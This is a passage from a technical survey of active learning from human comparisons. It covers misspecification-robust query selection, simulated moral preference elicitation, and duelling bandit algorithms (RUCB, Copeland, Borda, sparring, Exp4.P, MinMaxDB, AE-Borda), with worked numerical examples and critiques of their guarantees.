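The first score is ordinary expected information gain. In the second, D measures how much the learner's questions differ from those that will arise in use, so the score is higher for questions that bring the two distributions closer together. The setting λ controls how much this difference affects the score. In the chatbot example, the second score would favour asking intermediate users.

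The third score is meant to find questions where estimation error and misspecification bias point in the same direction, as they do for intermediate users. An answer to such a question should pull f̂ towards f̄ and so stop the two errors from reinforcing each other. Since f̄ is unknown, the learner trains a second model, g, as a substitute. This model must fit the answers so far but differ from f̂ by at least τ. The score is higher for questions on which f̂ and g differ by more than τ, and κ controls how sharply it rises.

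The theory behind this third score has a gap. Tang and colleagues state a theorem that the two errors point in the same direction whenever the difference between f̂ and f̄ is large enough, but the size of a difference doesn't determine its direction. For example, if the true value is 0, the best function in the class predicts 1, and the learner predicts −10, then the difference is large but the errors point in opposite directions. The case for the third score therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

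In these, the researchers compared R-IDeA with random selection, with information gain alone, and with a version called R-I that leaves out the third score. There were three tasks:

- In the curve-fitting task, the learner fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve, using 10 measurements.
- In the source-location task, it used 30 measurements of signal strength to locate two sources, but assumed the wrong values for the strength of the signals and the background.
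- In the drug-dosing task, it chose 10 times at which to take blood samples, and assumed the wrong model of how the body absorbs the drug.

With suitable settings, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks. In the curve-fitting task, R-I came second, ahead of random selection and information gain alone, and R-IDeA did about as well as a version that used the true f̄ instead of g. In the source-location task, the errors of information gain and R-I rose slightly with more data.

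Representative questions cannot fully explain R-IDeA's success. In the source-location and drug-dosing tasks, it asked the least representative questions of the four methods, yet predicted best. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the third score.

But the results depend on the settings. With λ = 1, R-IDeA did worse than random selection in the source-location task. With λ = 0.25, it did so in the drug-dosing task and in a harder version of the curve-fitting task. The researchers have no automatic way to choose λ and τ, which may be hard to choose well without knowing how the model is wrong.

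None of the three tasks involved preferences. Each measurement was a number, which gives the learner much more information than one comparison does. To use R-IDeA for comparisons, the learner would have to train g on noisy choices between two options, and the experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Simulated moral preferences

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how misspecification affects active learning from comparisons. Their main example is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Each patient has features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and years of life a transplant would add. A weighted sum of these features would misrepresent someone who gives more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young.

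The researchers simulated 50 people for each setting and asked each person between 5 and 50 questions. The learner always fitted a linear model to the differences between the two patients' features. It chose questions in one of three ways: at random, by picking the pair closest to the model's boundary between the two answers (much like the nearest-to-50% rule), or by expected information gain. The researchers then measured how often the fitted model correctly predicted a simulated person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons.

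When the simulated people also used a linear rule and answered consistently, both active methods beat random querying in every case. The researchers then made the linear model wrong in three ways.

| How the simulated people decided | What happened to the advantage of active querying |
|---|---|
| A small decision tree, with rules such as "if the patient is over 50" | With many features, information gain was slightly better than random after 30 questions. With few features, both active methods were similar to random or worse. |
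| A weighted sum with interactions between features | Both active methods could still beat random after 30 questions when there were far fewer interactions than features. |
| A weighted sum that included features hidden from the learner | The gap between active and random querying shrank as the number of hidden features grew. |

Active querying therefore kept its advantage when the mismatch was small and lost it as the mismatch grew. Accuracy also fell for all three ways of choosing questions. Keswani and colleagues think that when modelling errors are large, active querying brings no benefit but mostly does little harm.

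This result is much milder than the failures Sugiyama and Bach found. One possible reason is that a learner with at most 50 answers still has plenty of ordinary estimation error, which good questions can reduce even if they lead towards a slightly wrong fit. Another possible reason is that the learner chose each question from 1,000 randomly generated pairs with several features, so it was less likely to avoid an entire group of cases. The simulations don't separate these explanations or show what would happen after thousands of answers.

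Keswani and colleagues also simulated people whose preferences changed partway through, which breaks the assumption that one fixed reward function explains all the answers. With five features, information gain recovered well, especially from early changes. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random querying, and sometimes did worse. The old answers affected both the fitted model and the choice of new questions, so the learner kept asking questions suited to preferences the person no longer had.

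These tests used only simulated people, whose preferences were linear or tree-based. Real moral judgements may be more complex. Keswani and colleagues say that testing this would require studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random comparisons.

### Richer models and missing features

If the class of reward functions is too narrow, one remedy is to use a wider one. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested this with simulated users of assistive robots, who compared how different control settings affected them. The users' rewards were non-linear, so a linear reward model could not represent them, and better questions did not make up for this. With the same query rule, the linear model stopped improving before it could predict 90% of preferences correctly, while a flexible Gaussian process model continued to improve.

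The flexible model did not need to match the users exactly. Park and Collins generated rewards from four families of functions, only one of which matched the learner's assumptions. After 1,000 questions, the error was 6.9% for the matching family and between 6.4% and 7.7% for the others.

Flexibility did not help when the learner lacked a feature that users cared about. Missing features raised the error sharply, while irrelevant ones raised it only a little. Park and Collins therefore suggest keeping any feature that might plausibly matter, but not adding features indiscriminately, because each one gives the learner more to estimate from the same number of answers.

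Uncertainty-driven querying can also perform poorly when the model is correct but has many features. In the same simulations, choosing questions by information gain needed fewer answers than random querying when there were few features, but more when there were many. Park and Collins suggest that the rule favoured regions with little data, where plausible reward functions disagree mainly because each extrapolates differently. An active learner that does worse than random querying therefore does not necessarily have a misspecified reward function.

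## Choosing comparisons from win rates alone: duelling bandits

Duelling bandits avoid the failures described above by not fitting a reward function. The learner counts how often each option beats every other option and uses these counts to choose the next comparison. It still has to make assumptions about the win rates, although researchers have weakened them.

### What the early algorithms assumed

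Call the amount by which a win rate exceeds 50% its margin. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list three assumptions behind Interleaved Filter, the algorithm that Yue and colleagues proposed:

- Total order: the options can be listed from best to worst so that each one beats every option below it.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: if a is above b and b is above c, then a's margin over c is at least as large as a's margin over b and b's margin over c.
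- Stochastic triangle inequality: a's margin over c is no larger than the other two margins added together.

A Bradley–Terry model without ties always meets these conditions, but many other tables of win rates do not. In the table from earlier sections, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Strong transitivity fails because A's margin over C is 10 points while B's margin over C is 40.

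Interleaved Filter compares one reference option with all the others. It drops any option that clearly loses to the reference and replaces the reference with any option that clearly beats it. Beat the Mean, a later algorithm by Yue and Joachims, compares the option with the fewest duels so far with a random remaining one. It drops an option when its overall share of wins is clearly too low.

Beat the Mean needs only a relaxed form of transitivity, in which the best option's margins may be too small by a factor of up to γ. Its limit on regret contains γ⁷. In the A, B, C table, γ is 4 and γ⁷ is 16,384. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, measured γ for sets of search-ranking formulas and got 4.85 for a set of 16 and 47.3 for a set of 64. For the larger set, γ⁷ is about 500 billion. The developer also has to supply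 γ in advance, and if the value is too low, the algorithm may return the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner.

The same researchers drew random subsets of their 64 ranking formulas to check how often a total order exists. The chance fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because larger subsets more often contained a circle. A Condorcet winner existed in more than 97% of subsets of every size. The collection of 136 formulas discussed earlier was much less favourable, so the 97% figure may not carry over to other applications.

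### RUCB step by step

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), the algorithm that Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues introduced, assumes only that there is a Condorcet winner. Let w(a, b) be the number of times that a has beaten b, and n(a, b) the number of duels between them. In round t, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every pair, compute an optimistic estimate of the win rate: u(a, b) = w(a, b)/n(a, b) + √(α ln t / n(a, b)). Set u(a, a) to ½.
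2. Collect the options for which u(a, b) is at least ½ against every b. These might still be the Condorcet winner. Pick one at random as the champion, or pick any option at random if there are none.
3. Choose as opponent the option b with the highest u(b, champion).
4. Compare the two and record the result.

The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as people compare the two options more often and grows slowly while they don't. The parameter α controls its size and must be above ½ for the guarantee to hold.

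Suppose we have compared each pair in the A, B, C table 50 times, and the observed win rates match the true ones. With t = 150 and α = 0.51, the bonus is √(0.51 × 5.01 / 50), or about 0.23. The table below shows each option's optimistic win rates.

| | against A | against B | against C | Possible champion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.83 | 0.83 | Yes |
| B | 0.63 | – | 1.13 | Yes |
| C | 0.63 | 0.33 | – | No |

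The algorithm can't pick C as champion because even C's optimistic win rate against B is below ½. If it picks B, the opponent is A, which has the highest optimistic win rate against B. If it picks A, the opponent may be either B or C, because both have an optimistic win rate of 0.63 against A. The next duel is therefore A against B with probability ¾ and A against C with probability ¼. It won't be B against C, although that pair has the most lopsided result and an uncertainty bonus as large as any other.

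If the results keep matching the true rates, the algorithm has compared A with each rival about 335 times by round 720. Neither rival's optimistic win rate against A now reaches ½, so step 3 selects A as its own opponent. From then on the algorithm mostly compares A with itself, and returns to B and C occasionally as ln t grows. After a million rounds its total regret is about 75, whereas drawing the three pairs at random would give a total regret of about 67,000.

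In tests with simulated clicks on 16, 32 and 64 ranking formulas, RUCB had a tenth to a fifth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, the best earlier algorithm, which draws pairs at random and drops clear losers. The theory doesn't explain these results. Zoghi and colleagues ran the tests with α = 0.51, but their proof applies only after an initial period, which at that value lasts more than 10¹⁸³ rounds for three options and 90% confidence. With α = 1 the period is 270 rounds, but the bonuses are 40% larger, so the algorithm explores more.

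### Copeland algorithms

RUCB can fail to settle on an option if there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier circle, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%. After enough duels, every option clearly loses to another one, so no possible champion remains. In every later round, RUCB picks a champion at random and pairs it with the option that beats it.

One remedy is to look for the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. Regret then depends on how many more options the Copeland winner beats than the two being compared do, rather than on the margins. Zoghi and colleagues present two algorithms for this in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*.

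Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) keeps both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each win rate. Its champion is an option that would have the highest Copeland score if it won all its undecided contests. The opponent is an option whose contest with the champion is still undecided, preferably one that has clearly beaten the champion before. If the Copeland winner loses to only one option, the learner can rule out any other candidate after two clear defeats, without settling the rest of that candidate's contests.

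Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB) treats each option as a slot machine. To play option a, it picks a random opponent, repeats the duel until it is clear which of the two is better, and records 1 if a is better and 0 otherwise. An ordinary bandit algorithm then searches for the option with the highest average. SCB can waste many duels deciding between two poor options that are closely matched, whereas CCB can leave such pairs undecided.

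With K options and T rounds, CCB's regret is at most on the order of K² + K log T, and SCB's is at most on the order of K log K log T. The K² term matters when there are many options. Zoghi and colleagues mention that Bing runs 200 experiments at a time. With 200 options, and ignoring constants, K ln T reaches K² only after e²⁰⁰ rounds, so K² is the larger term for any realistic T.

Giving up the assumption of a Condorcet winner also requires some extra questions. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, give an example in which option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 by 60% to 40% each. Option 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each by 90% to 10%. If a learner can assume a Condorcet winner exists, it can identify option 1 by elimination, because each of the others clearly loses to something. A learner looking for a Copeland winner also has to check option 1's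 contests, which are closer and so take longer to settle. By the paper's measure of difficulty, a 60% contest takes about 18 times as many duels as a 90% one.

Komiyama and colleagues worked out the lowest long-run regret that any reliable Copeland algorithm can achieve, and found an algorithm that matches it. For sets of 16 ranking formulas from a Microsoft dataset, the factor multiplying log T in the guarantee averaged 670 for their algorithm and 880,000 for CCB. They don't know whether their algorithm can be computed efficiently, but a faster version has a factor of 730. The differences in actual regret were smaller. In one test on ranking formulas, the faster version had less than a third of the regret of the other algorithms.

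### Borda algorithms

Any ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner, as Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues pointed out when they introduced RUCB. To try an option, the learner compares it with a random opponent and records a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The long-run average is the option's Borda score, so the algorithm looks for the option with the highest average. This works for any fixed win-rate table, with or without a circle. However, half of the options people see are random opponents, so regret grows at a steady rate until the learner stops exploring and commits to a winner.

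Random opponents can also be uninformative. Suppose there are 100 options. Two of them always beat the remaining 98, and one of the two beats the other 60% of the time. Their Borda scores differ by only 0.2 percentage points, because their results differ only in the duel between them, and each score averages over 99 opponents. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a method by Jamieson and colleagues for win rates like these, which searches for a small set of opponents against which the leading options perform differently.

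### Sparring

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, proposed sparring, in which two ordinary bandit algorithms compete. One picks the left option and the other picks the right. After each duel, the algorithm whose option won receives a payoff of 1 and the other receives 0. In 16 tests with six options each, sparring had lower regret than the two earlier algorithms and their own two alternatives.

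Ailon and colleagues could not prove that the method works in general. An ordinary bandit algorithm usually assumes that each option's average payoff is fixed, but here the payoff depends on what the other player picks, which changes as that player learns. They thought the two players might get stuck on poor options together.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, solved this by using bandit algorithms that can cope with changing payoffs. Their proof starts from a short calculation. Suppose the left player picks a and the right player picks b. If either had picked some other option k instead, its expected payoff would have changed by

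left: P(k beats b) − P(a beats b)

right: P(k beats a) − P(b beats a)

The two terms being subtracted add up to 1. The average of the two lines is therefore

½ [P(k beats a) − ½] + ½ [P(k beats b) − ½]

which is the usual regret for the round, measured against k. If both players have low regret as ordinary bandits, the duelling bandit does too. The calculation makes no assumption about the win-rate table, whereas the guarantees that Ailon and colleagues proved for their other algorithms required a hidden value for each option and a particular link function.

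It also means sparring has a sensible result when preferences form a cycle. If average regret against every option k shrinks to zero, any margin by which an option beats the mixture of everything shown also shrinks to zero, so that mixture approaches a von Neumann winner.

The table compares the guarantees. Δ(a) is the margin by which the best option beats option a, and Δ is the smallest of these margins.

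| Algorithm | Assumptions | Regret, at most of the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | K log T / Δ |
| Beat the Mean | Total order; relaxed transitivity and triangle inequality for the best option | γ⁷ K log T / Δ |
| RUCB | Condorcet winner | K² + K log T |
| CCB | No exact ties | K² + K log T |
| SCB | No exact ties | K log K log T |
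| Sparring, fixed preferences | Condorcet winner | sum of log T / Δ(a) over the other options |
| Sparring, changing preferences | None | √(KT) |

The rates for RUCB, CCB and SCB leave out factors that grow when contests are close. CCB's also grows with the number of Copeland winners and the number of options that beat them. When there is a Condorcet winner, Saha and Gaillard's rate is the best possible, apart from a constant, and their algorithm doesn't need to be told beforehand whether preferences will change.

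### How the aims differ from uncertainty-driven querying

An uncertainty-driven learner will ask about two terrible replies if the answer would improve its reward function. A duelling bandit avoids such pairs because it asks mainly about options that may be the best. However, the name "duelling bandit" is sometimes used for learners with the aim of uncertainty-driven querying. For example, *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) describes a learner that assumes a Bradley–Terry model and picks a prompt and two replies to build a useful dataset.

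Once a duelling bandit has found its winner, it compares that option with itself, which gives no new information. Ailon and colleagues point out that a real system would show just one copy of the option. A laboratory collecting training data would have no reason to pay for such a comparison.

The remaining options can stay poorly measured. In the worked example, B and C have still duelled only 50 times after a million rounds. The bonus for that pair has grown to 0.38, so under RUCB's bounds B's true win rate against C could be as low as 52%. That is precise enough to find the Condorcet winner, but someone who later wanted the Borda winner would need to know whether the rate is above 80%.

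Saxena (2021), in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, found a similar problem when comparing a duelling bandit with uniform sampling for experiments in education. The bandit kept regret low, but under some conditions its data produced more false positives and were less likely to reveal real differences.

Asking mostly about a few pairs does less harm to duelling bandits such as RUCB than to a misspecified reward model. In the previous section, a Bradley–Terry fit ranked A or B first depending on how often the learner asked about each pair. RUCB estimates A's win rate against B only from duels between A and B, so extra questions about another pair cannot shift that estimate. RUCB can still go wrong if there is no Condorcet winner or if preferences change over time.

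The drawback is that the learner may have to measure up to K(K − 1)/2 pairs separately, because a result for A against B gives no information about A against a near-copy of B. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) traces the main difficulty to the K − 1 possible opponents against which each option could be tested. When only the winner is needed, good algorithms avoid working out the result for most of these pairs. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that even under strong transitivity, ranking all the options approximately correctly can take on the order of K² comparisons, while finding a nearly best option takes on the order of K.

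### Borrowing answers from similar pairs

Wang, Sun and Li (2025), in *Preference is More Than Comparisons*, tried to reduce the number of comparisons needed without fitting a reward function. When a person prefers a to b, their method also counts the answer as weaker evidence about similar pairs. It finds candidate pairs by comparing the options' features, then uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. In one example, the model was told that a customer strongly preferred prawn sushi to eel, and it gave a weight of 0.8 to the same customer preferring prawn to salmon roe.

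Suppose a pair has n answers in total, direct and borrowed. Let N be the number of direct answers plus the weights of the borrowed ones. The method estimates the win rate as total wins divided by N, and replaces RUCB's bonus with

√(α n ln t) / N

A borrowed answer with weight 1 narrows the interval as much as a direct one. A borrowed answer with a low weight widens it, because n rises by 1 while N hardly changes. With ten direct answers, borrowing one narrows the interval only if its weight is above 0.49.

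Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for their version of RUCB. The bound replaces the number of options, K, with the number of groups of similar options or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater. With 100 options in ten groups of ten, the K² term falls from 10,000 to 100. The bound gets looser as the smallest weight approaches zero.

The proof relies on a doubtful assumption about borrowed answers. If a beats b 60% of the time and the weight is 0.5, the assumption requires the option standing in for a to beat the option standing in for b 30% of the time (60% × 0.5). If every duel has a winner, the option standing in for b must then win the other 70%, but the same assumption allows it to win at most 40%, the rate at which b beats a. The assumption can therefore hold in both directions only when the weight is 1.

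Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers. They added it to RUCB and to Double Thompson Sampling, a similar algorithm that chooses pairs partly at random. They then compared the modified algorithms with the originals and with three learners that assume a Bradley–Terry model, including Saha's Maximum-Informative-Pair.

| Test | Options | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi and cars, with win rates from real people's rankings | 10 | 2,000 | The original bandits had lower regret than the Bradley–Terry learners, and borrowing lowered it further |
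| Synthetic design problems | 100 | 200 | The original bandits did poorly, and the Bradley–Terry learners did relatively better |
| Chatbot replies to five prompts | 20 per prompt | – | Borrowing improved both original bandits |

The amount of data per pair may explain the difference between the first two tests. Ten options make 45 pairs, so 2,000 rounds allow about 44 duels for each. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs and only 200 rounds, so most pairs are never compared, and even an imperfect reward function helps by predicting their results. In one of the design problems, over ten runs, ordinary RUCB spread its 2,000 questions over 1,650 pairs, while Maximum-Informative-Pair asked about only 89. RUCB with borrowed answers asked about 875, which the researchers consider a better balance between low regret and variety.

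Wang and colleagues attribute the Bradley–Terry learners' poor results on sushi and cars to misspecification. This is plausible because the win rates came from real rankings and the features mixed categories and numbers. But the borrowing methods also used GPT-3.5's judgements, which the competing methods did not, so their extra advantage doesn't come only from avoiding a reward function. The tests also used α = 0.1, well below the theory's minimum of ½.

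## Duelling bandits with contexts

The algorithms in the previous section estimate a single win-rate table, but the best option usually depends on the context. Keeping a separate table for every context would require too many answers. With 1,000 contexts and ten options in each, there are 45,000 win rates. Measuring each to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 answers, so measuring them all takes about 4.5 million. A chatbot may never see the same prompt twice, in which case most tables would stay empty.

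The learner therefore has to assume some connection between contexts. It can assume a set of policies to choose from, a class of functions that predict whole win-rate tables, or a model of each option's Borda score, and these assumptions fail in different ways.

### A von Neumann winner among policies

Dudík and colleagues assume only a finite set of policies, such as a set of decision trees. Two policies can fight a duel just as two options can. A context arrives, each policy picks an option for it, and a person compares the two options. The chance that policy π beats policy ρ is

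P(π beats ρ) = average over contexts x of P(π(x) beats ρ(x) in context x)

These chances form a win-rate table with a row and a column for each policy. By the earlier minimax argument, this table has a von Neumann winner no matter how preferences vary between contexts. The winner here is a random mixture of policies.

In the pizza example, the pooled preferences of three equal-sized groups form a cycle. Suppose the set contains three policies, one for each pizza, and each policy always serves its own pizza. The von Neumann winner then uses each policy a third of the time.

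Now suppose the learner can see which group a customer belongs to, and we add to its set a policy that serves each group its favourite. Against "always pepperoni", this policy ties in the group that likes pepperoni best and wins in the other two, so it wins (½ + 1 + 1)/3 = 83% of the time. It does equally well against the other two policies, so it is the Condorcet winner and the learner no longer needs to randomise. However, the learner can find this policy only if the set includes it.

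### Sparring with Exp4.P

The learner could treat each policy as an option and run an algorithm such as RUCB. Dudík and colleagues point out that regret would then grow at least in proportion to the number of policies. This is wasteful, because one comparison gives the learner information about every policy that would have picked either option.

Exp4.P, an existing algorithm for ordinary contextual bandits, makes use of this. It also tolerates payoffs that change over time, so two copies can play against each other. Sparring Exp4.P works as follows:

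1. Each copy gives every policy a weight.
2. When a context arrives, each copy adds up the weights of the policies that recommend each option, and draws an option at random, favouring those with more weight behind them.
3. A person compares the two options. The copy that picked the winner receives +1 and the other receives −1.
4. Each copy updates its weights, favouring policies whose recommendations have done well.

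Regret has its usual definition, except that the benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight. With K options, T rounds and N policies, the total is at most of the order of

√(KT ln(N/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences.

This limit grows very slowly with the number of policies. With ten options, 100,000 rounds, a million policies and δ = 0.05, it is about 4,100, ignoring constants, and with a million times as many policies it is about 5,500. The problem is that memory and computing time both grow in proportion to N. A computer can manage a million weights but not a million million, and even a modest class of decision trees can contain far more policies than that.

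### Letting a classifier search the policies

To avoid listing every policy, Dudík and colleagues assume access to a classification oracle, a program that takes a list of contexts, with a loss for each option in each context, and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. Ordinary classification software does roughly this without examining policies one by one.

For a fixed number of rounds, both of their oracle-based algorithms have people compare two options drawn uniformly at random. To estimate how policy π would do against policy ρ, the algorithms use the rounds in which people compared the options that these policies would have picked. With ten options, a given ordered pair comes up about once in 100 rounds, so each such answer counts 100 times. These estimates are noisy but correct on average, whatever people's preferences are.

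The algorithms then look for an approximate von Neumann winner in the estimated table:

- SparringFPL has two players. Each repeatedly asks the oracle for the policy that would have done best against the opponent's past choices, after adding random noise to the costs. The answer is an equal mixture of all the policies that one player chose.
- ProjectedGD has one player who gradually adjusts a mixture of policies. In each step, the oracle finds the policy that does best against the current mixture, and the player shifts the mixture to do better against that policy.

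In the remaining rounds, the learner draws both options from the mixture it has found. The table shows the guarantees, ignoring constants, with L = ln(N/δ) and the same numbers as before.

| Algorithm | Regret, at most of the order of | In the example | Main computing cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring Exp4.P | √(KTL) | 4,100 | A million weights in each copy |
| SparringFPL | (KT)^(2/3) L^(1/3) | 26,000 | 4 billion oracle calls |
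| ProjectedGD | (KT)^(2/3) L^(1/3) | 26,000 | 23 billion oracle calls |

The oracle algorithms are efficient in the theoretical sense that the computation they need does not grow in proportion to N. The theory still allows for billions of calls to a classifier, which would be impractical, although the algorithms might need far fewer. They also have higher regret, because they use many rounds for random comparisons and don't use early answers to improve later questions.

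Dudík and colleagues give a practical argument for this kind of random querying. Large companies often lack the infrastructure to update an experiment after every answer, so a fixed plan is easier to run. A fixed plan also avoids the problem that actively chosen questions cause when the reward model is misspecified. A poor set of policies limits how well the learner can do but does not bias the comparison between those policies.

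### MinMaxDB: predicting the whole win-rate table

Dudík and colleagues left a gap between a slow algorithm with low regret and faster ones with higher regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy closed it by making a stronger assumption, that the learner has a class of functions containing the true one. Each function maps a context to a complete table of win rates. The tables need not come from a reward function, and their preferences may be cyclic, which AURORA's function class does not allow.

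Call an option's win rate minus its loss rate its lead, so an option that wins 60% of the time has a lead of 0.2. In each round, their algorithm, MinMaxDB, does the following:

1. See the context.
2. Use a regression program to predict the lead of every option over every other. Call the predicted lead of i over b Ŷ(i, b).
3. Find a probability p(i) for each option such that, for every option i, [sum of Ŷ(i, b) p(b) over all b] + 2/(γ p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.
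4. Draw two options independently with these probabilities and ask a person to compare them.
5. Give the answer to the regression program.

The sum in step 3 is the predicted lead of option i over the learner's mixture. The other term on the left is large when the learner rarely shows option i. The learner can therefore neglect an option only if that option is predicted to lose to the mixture. The parameter γ controls how much the learner relies on its predictions. A small γ forces it to spread its comparisons widely, while a very large one lets it play close to a von Neumann winner of the predicted table.

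With three options and γ = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.015. The table below gives probabilities that meet the condition for two win-rate tables from earlier sections.

| Predicted win rates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B 60%, A beats C 60%, B beats C 90% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| A beats B 70%, B beats C 80%, C beats A 60% | 50% | 17% | 33% |

In the first row, A is the Condorcet winner and the learner almost always shows it. For C, the predicted lead over the mixture is −0.21 and the other term is 0.10, well below the limit. Cutting C's share to 0.5% would raise the other term to 0.40, which would break the condition. In the second row, preferences form a cycle, and the learner can play the von Neumann winner exactly.

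The proof shows that suitable probabilities always exist and that regret in each round is small unless the predictions are wrong about the pairs the learner tends to show. But if they are wrong about those pairs, the answers will improve the regression. Total regret is at most

√(5KT × regression error)

once there are enough rounds. The regression error is the program's total squared error minus that of the best function in the class. For a finite class, it grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. If the leads are linear in d features of the context and the two options, regret is at most of the order of √(dKT ln(T/d)), and the learner only has to maintain d weights. Computing the probabilities adds a cost that is polynomial in the number of options.

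This generality makes the guarantee weaker when there are no contexts. For a single unknown win-rate table, the guarantee grows with √(K³T), which is K times worse than the best possible rate.

### Best replies and best policies

MinMaxDB's guarantee concerns a stricter kind of regret than the one Dudík and colleagues used. Saha and Krishnamurthy distinguish two benchmarks:

- Policy regret compares the learner with the best single policy from a given set, used in every round.
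- Best-response regret compares it, separately in each round, with an opponent who knows the true win rates in that context and the learner's probabilities, and picks the option that does best against them.

For example, policy regret and best-response regret differ if customers from all three pizza groups keep arriving and the learner serves each pizza a third of the time. If the policy set contains only the three policies that always serve the same pizza, the learner's policy regret is zero on average, because each of those policies beats the learner's mixture exactly half the time. But its best-response regret stays at about 0.33 per round, because an opponent who knew each customer's favourite would win 83% of the time.

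Best-response regret uses the learner's probabilities of drawing each option, not the options it happens to draw. If it used the drawn options, no learner could succeed on a game like rock, paper, scissors. If the learner drew rock and paper, for example, an opponent who saw this could pick paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that, for any pair the learner draws in such a game, some option has an average lead of at least ½ over that pair.

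They also explain that without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear best-response regret, but sublinear policy regret is still achievable. If every user is new and no function in the class describes how tastes vary, the learner may not be able to infer from earlier answers what the next user wants, but it can still find out which policy in a fixed set does best on average.

In the earlier chatbot example, beginners and experts prefer style A 80% of the time and intermediate users only 30%. Suppose MinMaxDB models A's lead as a linear function of experience. If the three groups are equally common, the best line puts A's win rate at 63% for everyone, so the learner mostly shows A and incurs a regret of about 0.2 in most rounds with an intermediate user. However, MinMaxDB doesn't choose its users, so its data include those who contradict the model, whom the earlier D-optimal learner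 never asked.

Sparring Exp4.P could learn to show B to intermediate users if the set contained such a policy. The designer still has to think of the right pattern, but the guarantee holds even if a policy is missing, which only limits how well the learner can do.

A richer function class makes misspecification less likely. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) allows general classes of bounded reward functions in a setting without contexts. The learner picks the pair with the highest sum of their estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the difference between those rewards. The guarantee still requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the class contains the true reward function.

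### Why doing without realizability is hard

Someone who doubts that any function class is correct would want low policy regret without assuming realizability, using a reasonable amount of computation. For ordinary contextual bandits with randomly drawn contexts and payoffs, oracle-based algorithms already achieve the best regret rate, proportional to √T. Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that the usual proofs for these algorithms can't be adapted to duels.

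Those proofs estimate the regret of every policy with an error of about 1/√t after t rounds. With duels, that can be expensive. Suppose there are no contexts and three options:

- A always beats B.
- A and C tie.
- B beats C slightly more than half the time.

C's regret is the margin by which B beats it. The learner has to compare B with C to measure this margin, and each comparison adds about ¼ to its regret because B always loses to A. Measuring a win rate with an error of 1/√t takes on the order of t comparisons, so the learner would have to compare B with C in a fixed share of all rounds, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. An ordinary bandit doesn't have this problem because it can measure C by showing C, which adds little regret if C is nearly the best.

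The learner doesn't need C's exact regret to do well in this example, since it could show A. Saha and Krishnamurthy therefore describe their result as a weak form of hardness. It rules out one step in a proof but not an efficient algorithm, and they left open whether one exists.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) suggests a possible route by solving a related problem for ordinary bandits whose payoffs can change arbitrarily. Earlier oracle-based algorithms for that problem had regret proportional to T^(2/3) at best. The new algorithm achieves regret of √(KT ln(2N)), apart from a logarithmic factor, with a polynomial number of oracle calls. It adds random noise to the policies' scores, and its proof doesn't need an accurate regret estimate for every policy.

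Two copies of this algorithm could spar, as the copies of Exp4.P do, but the theorem would not cover them, because it requires an adversary to fix the payoffs before play begins and each sparring copy reacts to earlier duels. The learner must also be able to draw extra contexts from the same distribution, which is easy for a company with a large log of prompts.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an efficient algorithm with √T policy regret for duels and general policy sets. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) credits Saha and Schapire (2025) with an efficient algorithm for a linear version of contextual duelling bandits, which is a narrower problem.

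### Asking where the Borda score is uncertain

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, combine duelling bandits with uncertainty-driven querying. Their learner chooses both the context and the options to compare, as a laboratory can when it chooses which prompts to send to annotators. It doesn't have to show good options while it learns, but it should end with a policy that does well even in its worst context.

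The learner models the contextual Borda score, which is an option's average chance of beating a random opponent in a given context. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, starts with some random comparisons and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a smooth function to the answers, with an upper and a lower limit for every option's Borda score in every context.
2. In each context, find the highest upper limit and the highest lower limit. Choose the context with the largest gap between them.
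3. In that context, choose the option with the highest upper limit.
4. Draw its opponent uniformly at random and ask which is better.

Suppose the learner is considering two prompts, and the table shows the two leading replies to each.

| Prompt | Score of reply A | Score of reply B | Highest upper limit | Highest lower limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
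| 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

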